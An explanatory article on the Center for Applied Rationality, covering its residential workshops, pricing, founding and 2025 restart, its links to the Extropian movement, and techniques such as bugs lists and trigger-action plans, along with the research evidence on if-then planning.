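# From Extropian Self-Transformation to Rationality Workshops: The Center for Applied Rationality

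## What rationality workshops are and who ran them

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation in California that teaches techniques for thinking and deciding. Since 2012 it has done most of its teaching at residential workshops, where a couple of dozen guests live alongside the instructors for four and a half days. CFAR came out of a small circle in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members feared that artificial intelligence might one day destroy humanity. For years, most of CFAR's donations came from people who hoped the workshops would help with that danger. Some of the circle's people and ideas came from the Extropians, an early transhumanist group that in the 1990s promoted deliberate self-improvement through reason and technology.

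### True beliefs and effective action

"Rationality" in CFAR's name means two skills, which *Applied Rationality Workshops*, its page for prospective guests, lists as "Form true beliefs" and "Achieve one's goals". Philosophers call these epistemic and instrumental rationality. A person can have either without the other. Someone may know that a tooth needs a dentist and still put off the call for a year, or work efficiently on a business plan that rests on a false idea of what customers want. Applied rationality is the practice of improving both skills with techniques that people can learn.

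A good part of the early material came from psychologists' research on cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement that people make repeatedly in the same direction. In question substitution, for example, people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the swap. A guest at the January 2026 workshop near Austin, Texas, describes a class on this in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026). During the exercise, the guest realised that they judged how happy other people were by modelling those people on their own mind, in effect replacing "how happy is this person?" with "how happy would I be?" The guest calls this a simple and obvious error, but had never caught it before.

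CFAR's founders were devotees of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whose essays on reasoning, published between 2006 and 2009, are known as the Sequences. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum on rationality where CFAR still announces its workshops. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, which works on the risks of advanced AI. People in this circle regard AI as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many CFAR guests have come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

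### A workshop from the guest's side

CFAR's standard course is the mainline workshop, which is open to applicants from the public. Applicants fill in a form and then talk to a staff member, usually for ten to fifteen minutes. CFAR tells them the interview is to check fit and let them ask questions. Participants must be at least 18, with rare exceptions. Their median age is 25, and about a tenth are over 40. CFAR says they include physicians, nurses, teachers, entrepreneurs and software developers. It particularly recommends the course to students and to people about to choose or change a career.

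The workshop typically opens on a Wednesday at about 6:30 p.m. and continues for four full days after that. Breakfast is at 8 a.m., and scheduled activities run until 9 or 9:30 p.m., with a long lunch and frequent breaks. Many guests spend the free late evenings talking. Most people share rooms, and everyone eats together. On the last night, guests give very short "lightning talks" on any topic they like, and many stay until the next morning.

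A workshop has about 25 guests and a team of about a dozen, made up of five instructors, volunteers and other staff. For most of the day the guests split into three groups of about eight. The classes that the Australian guest enjoyed most began with about twenty minutes of practical examples from the instructor, followed by about forty minutes of practice in pairs with a worksheet. Some of the skills need a second person. In a class on disagreement, the guest argued a real point with a partner while both watched for the belief that their disagreement depended on. The guest already knew the theory but still found this much more useful than reading about it. Other classes had more theory and were too difficult for the guest to follow.

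CFAR advertises "96 hours of fully immersive instruction", which equals four full days and so must include sleep. The Australian guest counted about six hours of classes a day. Group activities took up another two or three hours, including a session in a barn where people did odd things or things they had long put off. People also met in small circles, three to a cabin with blankets, to talk about personal matters, and some cried.

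Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR and led its restart in 2025, explains the workshops' length in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). She writes that guests usually need two days to get used to strangers, and that four and a half days leaves time after that for unusually earnest conversation without wearing people out. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon describes how the staff deliberately helped guests make friends by arranging small classes and pair work and giving out flashcards of names and faces. In her view, friendship and rationality training are parts of the same thing. She may well be right, but this makes a workshop hard to evaluate, because a guest who goes home changed has had both training in techniques and nearly five days of intense company.

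Since the restart, about two thirds of the content has been classic material and about a third has been new. The classic classes include turning an intention into a concrete plan and consulting one's gut expectations before acting. Classes fill the first two days, and the second half is for fitting the new skills into everyday life. On the fourth day of the November 2025 workshop, participants spent three and a half hours on an activity called Questing. One person, the "hero", worked on any problem of their own for about ten minutes while a "sidekick" helped as directed, and then they swapped roles. Questing scored higher than any other activity in the exit survey.

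CFAR's staff discourage people from attending if they dislike being around others for more than twelve hours a day, or if they are under heavy stress or deadline pressure. Salamon also advises people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not come, or should at least ask their psychiatrist first.

### Prices and refunds

From 2012 to 2020 CFAR charged $3,900. Using official US inflation figures, Salamon calculates that the 2012 price equals roughly $5,500 in 2025 money. In 2025 she replaced the flat price with a sliding scale from $2,000 to $5,000. Guests who were under 25 or earned less than $75,000 a year paid the minimum, and guests without dependents who earned more than $170,000 paid the maximum. After inflation, even the maximum was somewhat less than the first guests had paid. By December 2026 the scale ran from $1,900 to $4,900.

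The price includes meals, lodging, a printed copy of CFAR's 200-page handbook and four coaching calls afterwards. Financial aid is available for people who cannot afford the minimum. Participants who decide two weeks after getting home that the workshop was not worth it can ask for a refund, which CFAR also offered in its earlier years.

Fees do not reliably cover costs. Salamon estimates that a workshop with 25 guests paying full price would make a profit, but the November 2025 workshop lost about $28,400.

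### Founding and growth, 2011 to 2020

CFAR's founders incorporated it in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation, according to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. People around MIRI called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" at the time. MIRI announced the present name in May 2012, and the founders amended the articles of incorporation to match in July 2012. By then the same circle had tried out the workshop format at several training camps.

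The four founders were Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. Galef, a writer, was president. Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008 and became executive director. Smith, who goes by the name Valentine, taught at the workshops. Critch, a mathematician, contributed to the curriculum partly by example. CFAR's staff developed one of their techniques by closely studying how he had tackled a motivational problem of his own. Yudkowsky is not usually listed as a founder, although Salamon says she took up the work at his suggestion.

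Galef and Salamon kept their posts until the end of 2016. That December, Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety. Galef then left the presidency to work on a project for helping decision-makers improve their judgement. Salamon succeeded her as president, and Pete Michaud took over as executive director. Timothy Telleen-Lawton replaced Michaud in February 2018, when CFAR also announced that it had acquired a permanent venue.

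Rice and Naik count seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. By early 2020 CFAR had run about sixty retreats of four days or more. Most took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, but instructors also travelled to Boston, New York, Oxford, Melbourne and elsewhere. Not all retreats were for the general public; one in November 2017 was for MIRI's researchers.

Salamon gives a figure of about 1,900 guests at programmes lasting four and a half days or longer. She notes that she added up the attendance of many separate programmes, so anyone who came more than once is counted each time. On its website, CFAR claims 1,317 workshop alumni. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure repeat visits, because the larger covers every programme of that length and the smaller may cover only workshops. The number of individuals is probably between the two.

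### The pause and the restart

In June 2020, with the pandemic ruling out residential events, CFAR announced a sabbatical. Adam Scholl, one of the instructors, wrote that the staff were reading and considering what to do next, perhaps online workshops or mentoring by video. By September they were testing a coaching programme. A long silence followed, partly because of the pandemic and partly because Salamon had come to doubt how the organisation worked.

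*CFAR's 2025/6 Updates and Fundraiser* (2025) describes the organisation as having been "pretty quiet" from 2020 until the middle of 2025. The one exception was in autumn 2022, when John Steidley and Irena Kotíková organised four free workshops in a Czech village about ninety minutes from Prague. The call for applications, *applications are open for cfar workshops in prague this fall* (2022), attributed the lack of a fee partly to the material being experimental and partly to a wish to stop treating the workshop as a product for sale. Salamon later added that funding had been easier to get when CFAR planned them. The organisers also asked guests what they wanted instead of starting from a list of their problems, or "bugs", as CFAR had done before and did again in 2025.

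The revival began in June 2025 with an experimental mini-workshop that staff member Davis Kingsley put together at a summer camp. The organisation then held a pilot workshop in California from 5 to 9 November 2025, which CFAR describes as its first mainline workshop since 2022, and a second pilot near Austin from 21 to 25 January 2026. At the same time, Salamon asked people to call the organisation "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so that it would not seem to claim to be the one canonical place for the subject. After several readers said this was awkward, she allowed "the" where the grammar needed it.

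The revived CFAR is much smaller. Full-time staff did most of the teaching before 2020, whereas all the instructors and curriculum developers now work very part-time for hourly pay. It has given up its office but keeps a venue in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast, which it also rents to other groups. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000 available, enough for roughly four months, and Salamon estimated that it needed another $200,000 in donations to get through 2026 comfortably. She had no proven plan for making CFAR financially viable. She wrote that if the new approach failed financially, she would close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

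Salamon expected about four mainline workshops in 2026, but the pace has been slower. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, posted on 16 June 2026, Kingsley and a colleague who posts as pregreene could point to only two since the restart, the pilots of November and January. They announced a third for 30 September to 4 October in the Bay Area. It very probably went ahead, since they wrote in their next announcement, on 3 December 2026, of "other workshops we've been running recently", though they did not mention the autumn one by date. The next workshop is due to run in the Bay Area from 23 to 27 March 2027, with the same length and mixture of old and new classes.

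## The Extropian ideal and the path to the first rationality camps

Extropianism developed in Los Angeles at the end of the 1980s. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had studied at Oxford, moved to California for a doctorate and worked out a creed of unlimited improvement there with a friend who went by the name Tom Morrow. In 1990 More published the first version of the Extropian Principles. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine *Extropy* brought together the people who started an email list in 1991 and held a first conference in 1994. They called themselves transhumanists, meaning that they wanted to use science and technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death.

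Extropians used the word "extropy" for what they wanted to increase. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as a measure of eight things, including intelligence, vitality, diversity and opportunity. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, shortened the list to a system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and "capacity and drive for improvement". The word plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, but More meant it as a metaphor and gave no way to calculate it.

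### Self-transformation in four versions

The Lifeboat Foundation's website has a copy of version 2.01 of Max More's Extropian Principles, dated August 1992. That version's principle of self-transformation was a commitment to continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement through reason, personal responsibility and experiment. A separate phrase added biological and neurological augmentation. The principle therefore already combined two different projects, learning to think better and altering the body and brain, and More kept both in every later version.

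He explained what this required of a person in version 2.6, which he posted to the mailing list in July 1996 for newer subscribers. Extropians had to keep questioning their own beliefs, behaviour and strategies, and to take pride in learning from mistakes. They should value themselves as they were without ever being satisfied, because a probing mind can always picture a better self. They should follow new research and try promising methods on themselves, judging the risks for themselves, and More insisted that no government should stop them. The programme extended to biostasis, preserving people at death in the hope of reviving them, and "uploading", moving a personality out of its biological body.

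| Version | How people improve | Augmentation | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 (1992) | Reason and critical thinking, personal responsibility, experimentation | Biological and neurological | — |
| 2.6 (1996) | As in 1992 | As in 1992 | Brain-enhancing drugs, computers, General Semantics, fuzzy logic, meditation, visualisation, accelerated learning, applied cognitive psychology |
| 3.0 (1998) | Critical and creative thinking, personal responsibility, experimentation | As before, with emotional and psychological refinement | Drugs, computers, thinking skills, meditation, visualisation, accelerated learning, applied cognitive psychology |
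| 3.11 (2003) | As in 1998, plus perpetual learning and "proactivity" | Physiological and neurological, with the same refinement | Drugs, information technology, thinking skills, cognitive techniques and training, accelerated learning, applied cognitive psychology |

The list of methods shifted slightly towards teachable skills. General Semantics, which trains people to notice the gap between words and things, disappeared after 1996. Thinking skills appeared in 1998 and "cognitive techniques and training" in 2003, by which time meditation was gone. But these changes were small, and the list included drugs and computers throughout.

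For a while in 1996, More intended to drop self-transformation as a separate principle. Peter Voss, another Extropian, had told him that most people can't remember more than four or five items. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) therefore planned to make it one of the main parts of a broader principle called "Limitless Improvement" or "Boundless Improvement". One subscriber, Eric Watt Forste, saw the advantage of a shorter list but said he would hate to abandon the idea entirely. In the same series of messages, More guessed that the next version might have only four principles. In September he sketched one of them, Self-Ownership, which included "sovereign rationality" and the self-discipline to achieve one's goals.

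Two years later, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list to comment on a draft that instead expanded the five principles to seven. Self-transformation remained a separate principle, now listed second. He also wanted a slightly more sober style, which the finished text has in places, although one passage still ends with "Forward! Upward! Outward!"

The most interesting change concerned reason. In 1996 the section on self-transformation opened by affirming reason, critical inquiry, intellectual independence and honesty. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) moved most of that passage into a new seventh principle, Rational Thinking. He added that science can help people overcome their "cognitive and sensory biases", and that people tend to defend whatever explanation they find comfortable. He also accepted that feelings and intuitions carry useful information, but treated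 them as unconscious processing whose accuracy is uncertain. That is close to the view behind CFAR's classes on consulting gut expectations, though More stated it as an attitude, without giving an exercise for finding out when an intuition is accurate.

### Optimism as a discipline

One Extropian principle was devoted to optimism, the part of Extropianism that fits CFAR's teaching least well. More's essay *Dynamic Optimism* first appeared in 1990. Dan Fabulich reposted a revised version to the mailing list in *Re: Help! Leisure or Extro-Holocaust?* (Fabulich, 1997), replying to a subscriber who felt she was falling behind and slowly dying. He told her that the essay made extropy great for him.

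More described dynamic optimism as an active attitude that creates the conditions for success by concentrating on possibilities. He listed twelve traits of the dynamic optimist. Five concern how the optimist interprets experience, such as focusing selectively on what is enjoyable or constructive and refusing to complain. The other seven concern how the optimist influences outcomes, including self-confidence, willingness to experiment, and rationality. Under rationality, he asked people to proportion their beliefs to the evidence and not to confuse what they wish with what is true.

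Max More recommended daily and weekly sessions of meditation and life review for people to reassess their goals and check that their optimism had not turned into passive hoping. He also advised them to test their ideas on critics who shared their aims. He adapted the thinking patterns from cognitive therapy, a treatment for depression and anxiety that trains patients to notice and correct distorted thoughts, and credited the therapists David Burns and Albert Ellis. In one of his examples, a woman does badly at her first job interview and decides that nobody will ever employ her. An optimist would treat the interview as one event, work out what went wrong, and practise her answers for the next one.

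Max More defended optimism by pointing to its results. He relied on the psychologist Martin Seligman's study of insurance salespeople at Met Life, in which the optimists in the regular sales force outsold the pessimists by 8% in the first year and 31% in the second. The company also hired 129 people who had failed its usual career test but scored high on optimism. They outsold the regular pessimists by 21% in the first year and 57% in the second. These are large differences, but selling insurance rewards people who keep going after many refusals. A teacher of rationality would want to know whether the optimists judged their chances more accurately, and the study gives no reason to think they did.

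When list members complained about the word "dynamic", More proposed "Practical Optimism" because he wanted a name that suggested critical rather than mindless optimism. Version 3.0 used the new name.

### What Extropians did in practice

The fullest picture of Extropian habits comes from *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a feature for the London *Observer* for which McClellan visited More and his friends in California. Many of them had taken new names as a first step in remaking themselves. More was originally Max O'Connor, and James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes More's explanation that the new name would be "a constant reminder to keep moving forward". Others called themselves Mark Plus and Jay Prime Positive.

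More told Jim McClellan that it was very Extropian to experiment with one's way of life, such as by trying smart drugs, visualisation, playing with identities online or unconventional households. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, shared a house in Sunnyvale with two other Extropians so that they could "increase each other's productivity". She had also published a five-point plan for fighting entropy, in which she advised readers to care for their minds, care for their bodies, plan their finances, learn self-defence and sign a cryonics contract to have a company freeze them when they died. Cryonics was common in the group, and several members had joined through it.

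McClellan enjoyed the eccentrics and, as a feature writer, probably picked the most colourful ones, but his account still makes it fairly clear that Extropians pursued self-transformation alone or with housemates. The movement was tiny, with about 360 paying members and another 500 people reading the email list. Its institute, an upstairs room in More's apartment, barely covered its costs. Members talked about offering courses in future studies, but McClellan describes no class or set of exercises that a newcomer could take.

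More's own experiments with drugs went rather badly. In an interview from around 2006 in Freyermuth's *The Future Hasn't Started Yet*, he said he now took far less than he used to. Piracetam, a popular smart drug, had done nothing for him in several trials, except once when he took about sixty pills on the day of his doctoral qualifying exam and felt unusually focused. Modafinil kept him alert but made him itch. He had come to think that brain chemistry was only part of the problem and that people should focus on how they use their abilities, including their "cognitive habits".

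### From the Extropians' list to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced two web pages to the Extropians' list on 18 November 1996. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) recommended one page as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be. Transhumanists called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, and Yudkowsky wanted to get there "as fast as possible". The other page was a practical guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. It began from what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, since evolution would otherwise have adopted it already. Anyone seeking such an enhancement should therefore expect it to make something else worse. At this stage, Yudkowsky shared the Extropian interest in augmenting the brain.

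He was also impatient with his fellow subscribers. Ten days later they were debating whether to approach someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to that person himself in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, saying that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

Yudkowsky soon began drawing people away into groups of his own. In April 1999 he used the Extropians' list to recruit for a new one, and in *LIST: Singularitarians* he warned applicants that he might turn them down. Another list, SL4, began on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", and subscribers discussed superintelligent AI and existential risk. The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, followed in July 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, his draft programme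 for reaching the Singularity, Yudkowsky had written that he intended to spend his life making it real.

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes Yudkowsky's frustration on SL4 with people who could not think in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a claim. He then went quiet and worked on AI directly. When he made less progress than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills that AI safety research needed until enough people had them.

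His partner in this was Robin Hanson, an economist who also had Extropian credentials. In 1995, McClellan ranked Hanson as the leading thinker in the Extropian magazine and mentioned his idea for a market in which people would bet on disputed questions. Hanson's website still hosts *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), fifteen messages from a two-week argument on the Extropians' list. In November 2006, Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. In *A brief history of LessWrong*, Bloom (2019) describes the blog's theme as bringing one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking.

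Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, at about one essay a day. In early 2009 he used them as starting material for LessWrong, a new site where readers could also post. The site's own history dates the launch to February, while the EA Forum dates it to early March. Some of the first users came from SL4, so a few people may well have followed Yudkowsky from the Extropians' list to LessWrong.

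### The case for a rationality dojo

From the start of Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote about training rationality like a martial art. In "The Martial Art of Rationality", posted in November 2006, he argued that people share the same basic mental machinery just as they share the same muscles, so a person with an ordinary brain might learn to use it properly, as a person with an ordinary hand can learn to make a fist. He thought the mental art was harder to teach because a student cannot watch a teacher think.

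Yudkowsky took the idea up again in March 2009, in a series of LessWrong essays. In "A Sense That More Is Possible" he asked why cities have many martial arts schools but no rationality schools. He attributed this partly to the fact that it is harder to verify that you have reasoned well than that you have hit someone. But he put it down more to a lack of ambition, since many people want to fight and believe a systematic art could make them visibly formidable, while hardly anyone expected the same of rationality. He wanted people to train and test rationality as seriously as they do martial arts.

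He also saw how such schools could go wrong. "Epistemic Viciousness" discussed the philosopher Gillian Russell's complaint that martial arts students defer to their masters and seldom test their techniques in a real fight, so bad techniques survive. "Schools Proliferating Without Evidence" compared this with psychotherapy, where rival schools had multiplied without showing that their particular theories helped patients.

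His proposed remedy, in "3 Levels of Rationality Verification", was to sort tests by purpose. A school could stay honest by giving its students realistic challenges on which its reputation depended. Researchers comparing two teaching methods would need a measure, even a rough one, that they could repeat across many students. An organisation that wanted to award certificates or choose staff would need a stricter test that people could not pass by studying for it. CFAR made a first attempt at an experimental test in 2012.

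Yudkowsky asked for schools, exercises and a way to tell whether the exercises worked. This was a much more specific demand than anything in the Extropian Principles, in which Max More told people to hone their rationality but left them to find the means.

### The camps of 2011 and 2012

The first camp took place two years later, from 28 May to 4 June 2011. Salamon had announced it on LessWrong in April as a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". As the title suggests, the organisers wanted guests to reason better, become more effective in their own lives, and think about threats to humanity. Salamon had set out to address people's difficulty in thinking clearly about AI.

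A Rationality Boot Camp followed almost at once. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates it from mid-June to August, but the blogger John Faben published a post called "The first four days" on 12 June, so it probably began around the 8th. It lasted roughly two months, by far the longest of the early camps, and was still running when CFAR's founders incorporated the organisation that July.

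Salamon announced three more mini-camps for 2012, on 11–13 May, 22–24 June and 21–28 July. The new title, "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness", no longer mentioned existential risk. The change fits an organisation that was beginning to offer its classes to a wider public, though she may only have wanted a shorter title. The first two camps lasted three days each and the third lasted eight. CFAR's workshops eventually ran for four and a half days, between those two lengths.

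On 29 March 2012, the day Salamon announced these camps, the organisation also launched the CFAR Exercise Prize, which asked LessWrong's readers to invent exercises for teaching particular mental skills. The first camp was only six weeks away, so much of the curriculum was evidently still unwritten. Yudkowsky set the first task, which was to invent exercises for "Check Consequentialism", the skill of noticing whether one's reasons for doing something are really about its results. For instance, someone might keep going to a class because they have already paid for it, rather than because of what they will get from the remaining sessions. More requests followed, and the organisers awarded several prizes. In August another camp, SPARC, taught mathematics and rationality to high-school students at Berkeley.

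### What came from the Extropians and what only looks similar

The case that CFAR descends from the Extropians rests mostly on personal connections, and these are strong. Yudkowsky recruited on the Extropians' list, and Hanson wrote for their magazine. A third link is Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to make existential risk an academic subject. In 1998, More thanked him for comments on drafts of the Principles, and an early snapshot of Overcoming Bias in Timelines Wiki lists him as a contributor. CFAR's founders were connected to the Extropians indirectly, through Yudkowsky's essays and, in Salamon's case, a job at his institute.

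It is harder to show that these people brought the Extropian ideal of self-transformation with them. *A double feature on the Extropians* credits the Extropians with a large influence on effective altruism and the rationality community, and names Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom as prominent members. It also finds much of today's debate about AI and existential risk in messages from 1996. This is good evidence that the conversation about the future of technology was continuous, but it does not show that the rationality community's interest in self-improvement came from the Extropians. According to LessWrong's history, Yudkowsky taught rationality because he could not find people who reasoned well enough to help him with AI.

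More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, points to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong as the places where transhumanists' preoccupation with cognitive bias is most evident. He is counting the blogs as transhumanist, which is reasonable given who wrote them. He doesn't say that their writers got their interest in bias from him, and the reading lists he attached to the Principles in 1996 and 1998 suggest they didn't. The lists contain Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, Richard Dawkins and a great deal of science fiction, but nothing by Daniel Kahneman or Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose experiments on judgement are discussed throughout the Sequences. The closest item is probably Michael Shermer's *Why People Believe Weird Things*. On this evidence, the research on judgement and bias was a separate influence on CFAR, and a more important one for the content of the early classes.

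Some of the overlap in reading comes from a shared background. Both of More's lists include Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky calls it one of his major childhood influences and says he read it at nine, in 1988 or 1989. More had not yet published any version of the Principles, so Yudkowsky cannot have found the book through them. General Semantics may be a similar case. More recommended it in 1996, and Yudkowsky is fond of its slogan that the map is not the territory, but the slogan was already decades old and familiar to science fiction readers.

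Little beyond resemblance links CFAR's methods to the Extropians'. Max More used cognitive therapy, while CFAR came to teach Focusing, the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting vague feelings into words, but the two groups seem to have borrowed separately from the large field of psychotherapy. The same is true of productivity writing. Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* was on More's lists, and CFAR also teaches people to work out what they want before planning how to get it, but so do many other courses and books. The recorded origins of early CFAR exercises tend to be within CFAR or the LessWrong community, as with the prizes for LessWrong's readers or the technique that the staff worked out by studying Andrew Critch.

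The workshop itself resembles the human potential movement more than it does the Extropians. The movement was a loose collection of therapies and seminars, many of them Californian, that from the 1960s promised ordinary people a fuller life, often through several intense days in a group. The Extropians knew they owed it something. On their email list, Brodsky (1996), in *Re: Extropian Optimism*, said that dynamic optimism was nothing new and compared it to Dale Carnegie and to est, a seminar business of the 1970s. He called est a cult but thought it contained "a grain of truth". The Extropians took the movement's language of self-actualisation and self-esteem, but they mostly met by email and at the occasional conference. The close company and personal talk of a CFAR workshop would be more familiar to an est graduate than to a subscriber to the Extropians' list.

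CFAR also departs from the Extropian ideal, most obviously over technology. More held that humanists rely on education and culture to improve human nature, whereas transhumanists want to change the biology as well. By that standard a CFAR workshop is a humanist project, since it uses no drugs or implants. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because More counted psychological methods as technology in a broad sense, and by about 2006 his own disappointments had led him to stress habits of thought. Yudkowsky had moved the same way, apparently independently, from a 1996 guide to enhancing the brain to essays on using the brain one already has.

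They also differed in what they expected from the future. More wrote in the Principles that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". Yudkowsky at first held much the same view and wanted to reach the Singularity quickly, but the circle that founded CFAR had come to fear it.

The two would disagree about the role of optimism in thinking. Overcoming Bias and LessWrong treated calibration as an ideal, meaning that about 70% of the things you call 70% likely should happen. More did not reject this. He distinguished probability estimates from attitudes and said his optimism was chiefly an attitude. But he also told people to fuel their actions with positive expectations, and praised optimists whose confidence in reaching their goals "cannot easily be shaken". Someone who starts a company with a one-in-ten chance of success can work hard at it and still believe those odds. But if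 their confidence is hard to shake, they will be slow to notice when the chance has dropped to one in a hundred. CFAR's classes on gut expectations often have people picture their plan failing and check whether they feel surprised, which is close to the opposite of dwelling on positive possibilities.

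## Techniques for planning and carrying out intentions

Much of a CFAR workshop deals with the gap between intending to do something and doing it. A typical case would be a student who finished the first chapter of her thesis but has put off the second for two months. She has most mornings free and sits down each day meaning to write, but she answers email and reads the news until lunch. CFAR teaches several techniques she could use, which address different reasons for the delay.

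### The handbook and its confidence grades

CFAR's staff set out the steps in a participant handbook, which grew from the worksheets and notes they handed out in class. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, put it into its present form around 2016. He had left CFAR by January 2020, when he announced the handbook's public release in *CFAR Participant Handbook now available to all*. He said there that he had largely rewritten material by Anna Salamon, Valentine Smith, Dan Keys and other colleagues. In 2022 he and the LessWrong team republished the handbook as a series of web pages. CFAR's list of classes for its autumn 2026 workshop includes four of the techniques.

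In its introduction to Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021), CFAR warns readers not to expect much from the book alone. The staff don't know what happens to people who try the techniques without attending a workshop, but they guess that usually not much happens, just as reading about a tennis stroke probably won't improve anyone's game.

CFAR grades its main classes by how confident it is in each. Trigger-action plans get the top grade, "established and confirmed", which CFAR reserves for well-tested ideas and for methods with reliably large effects. The inner simulator is one step down, at "firm". Goal factoring, aversion factoring and resolve cycles are "anecdotally strong", meaning CFAR has refined them using participants' feedback but there is little or no formal research behind them.

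### The bugs list

CFAR borrows the programming term "bug" for anything in a person's life that regularly goes wrong. People also write down "feature requests", which are things that could be much better. A typical entry in *A Taxonomy of Bugs (Lists)* is "I keep putting off that one project".

In person the exercise takes 15 to 25 minutes, and people write the whole time. *Building a Bugs List prompts* has six prompts, which all ask much the same question from different directions:

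1. Write down as many bugs and feature requests as you can.
2. Imagine that a genie will fix everything on the list but will then freeze your personality, so that you can never improve anything else. Add whatever you would regret leaving out.
3. Picture someone who knows you well reading the list over your shoulder. Add what they think you have forgotten.
4. Walk through your week in your mind, starting from waking up on Monday, and look for snags and opportunities.
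5. Pause for ten to thirty seconds on each of fifteen areas of life, such as work, money, sleep, friends and emotions.
6. Think about harder matters, including things you regret saying, chances you didn't take, and anything you would be embarrassed for your heroes to know.

The student's first entry is "thesis chapter". By the fourth prompt she has also written "I open my email before anything else" and "I haven't spoken to my supervisor since November". The later entries are more useful because she can act on them this week. *training regime day 2 searching for bugs* also recommends making the list because people know their own problems well and want to solve them, which makes the problems good practice material for the other techniques.

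CFAR gives the bugs list no confidence grade and cites no psychology for it. One reader who had spent about 60 hours on CFAR's material called it probably the most useful technique. The list is mainly a way of choosing what to work on, so its value depends heavily on what the person does next.

### Trigger-action plans

A trigger-action plan (TAP) has the form "when X happens, I will do Y". CFAR introduces the idea with a digger wasp that the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched in 1879. The wasp left a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she went in to inspect the burrow. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times, and she never changed her routine, though other wasps gave up theirs after a few rounds. CFAR thinks much human behaviour also consists of small automatic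 responses to cues, like reaching for a phone when it buzzes, and that people can add new ones on purpose.

*Trigger-Action Planning* gives four steps: choosing a goal, finding a trigger that will occur naturally, deciding on an action to follow it, and rehearsing the link between trigger and action. The trigger should be concrete and close to the behaviour, so "when the microwave beeps" is better than "at dinnertime". The action should be small. CFAR tells people to close their eyes and imagine the whole sequence ten times, and to add only one or two plans at a time.

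The student works out that she loses her mornings at the moment she puts her coffee on the desk and opens her browser. So her plan is "when I hear the mug touch the desk, I will open the chapter file". She doesn't plan to write 500 words, because on a bad day that would take willpower and she would skip it.

CFAR learned from its own failures to keep planned actions small. Earlier classes had people make plans such as "when I touch the door handle, I will take the stairs". When staff followed up, they found that many participants had instead learned to touch the handle, take the lift and feel guilty. CFAR now suggests that people plan only to look at the stairs, which reminds them that they have a choice. Sabien got himself to use his exercise machine by touching it each morning as he left his bedroom. If someone notices the trigger for two weeks but never takes the stairs, CFAR advises them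 to stop adjusting the plan and look for another obstacle, such as a conflict between two things they want.

### How well if-then plans work

Psychologists call these plans implementation intentions. Peter Gollwitzer developed the idea in the 1990s, and Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan lets a cue in the situation trigger the action. The student no longer has to decide each morning when to begin, because she has already decided to start when she hears the mug.

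*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, combined 94 independent tests with 8,461 participants. On average, people who formed such plans did better than comparison groups by 0.65 standard deviations, which Gollwitzer and Sheeran called a medium to large effect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average planner does better than about 74% of people without a plan. In the 34 studies of personal or health goals, which are closer to what people bring to a workshop, the effect was 0.59.

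*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests. Effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. At the low end, the average planner does better than about 61% of the comparison group. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted to reach the goal. The first two results support CFAR's instructions, though CFAR cites no study for its insistence on ten rehearsals. Gollwitzer co-wrote both reviews of his own idea, and researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so the true averages may be somewhat lower. This is still far better evidence than CFAR has for any of its other planning techniques.

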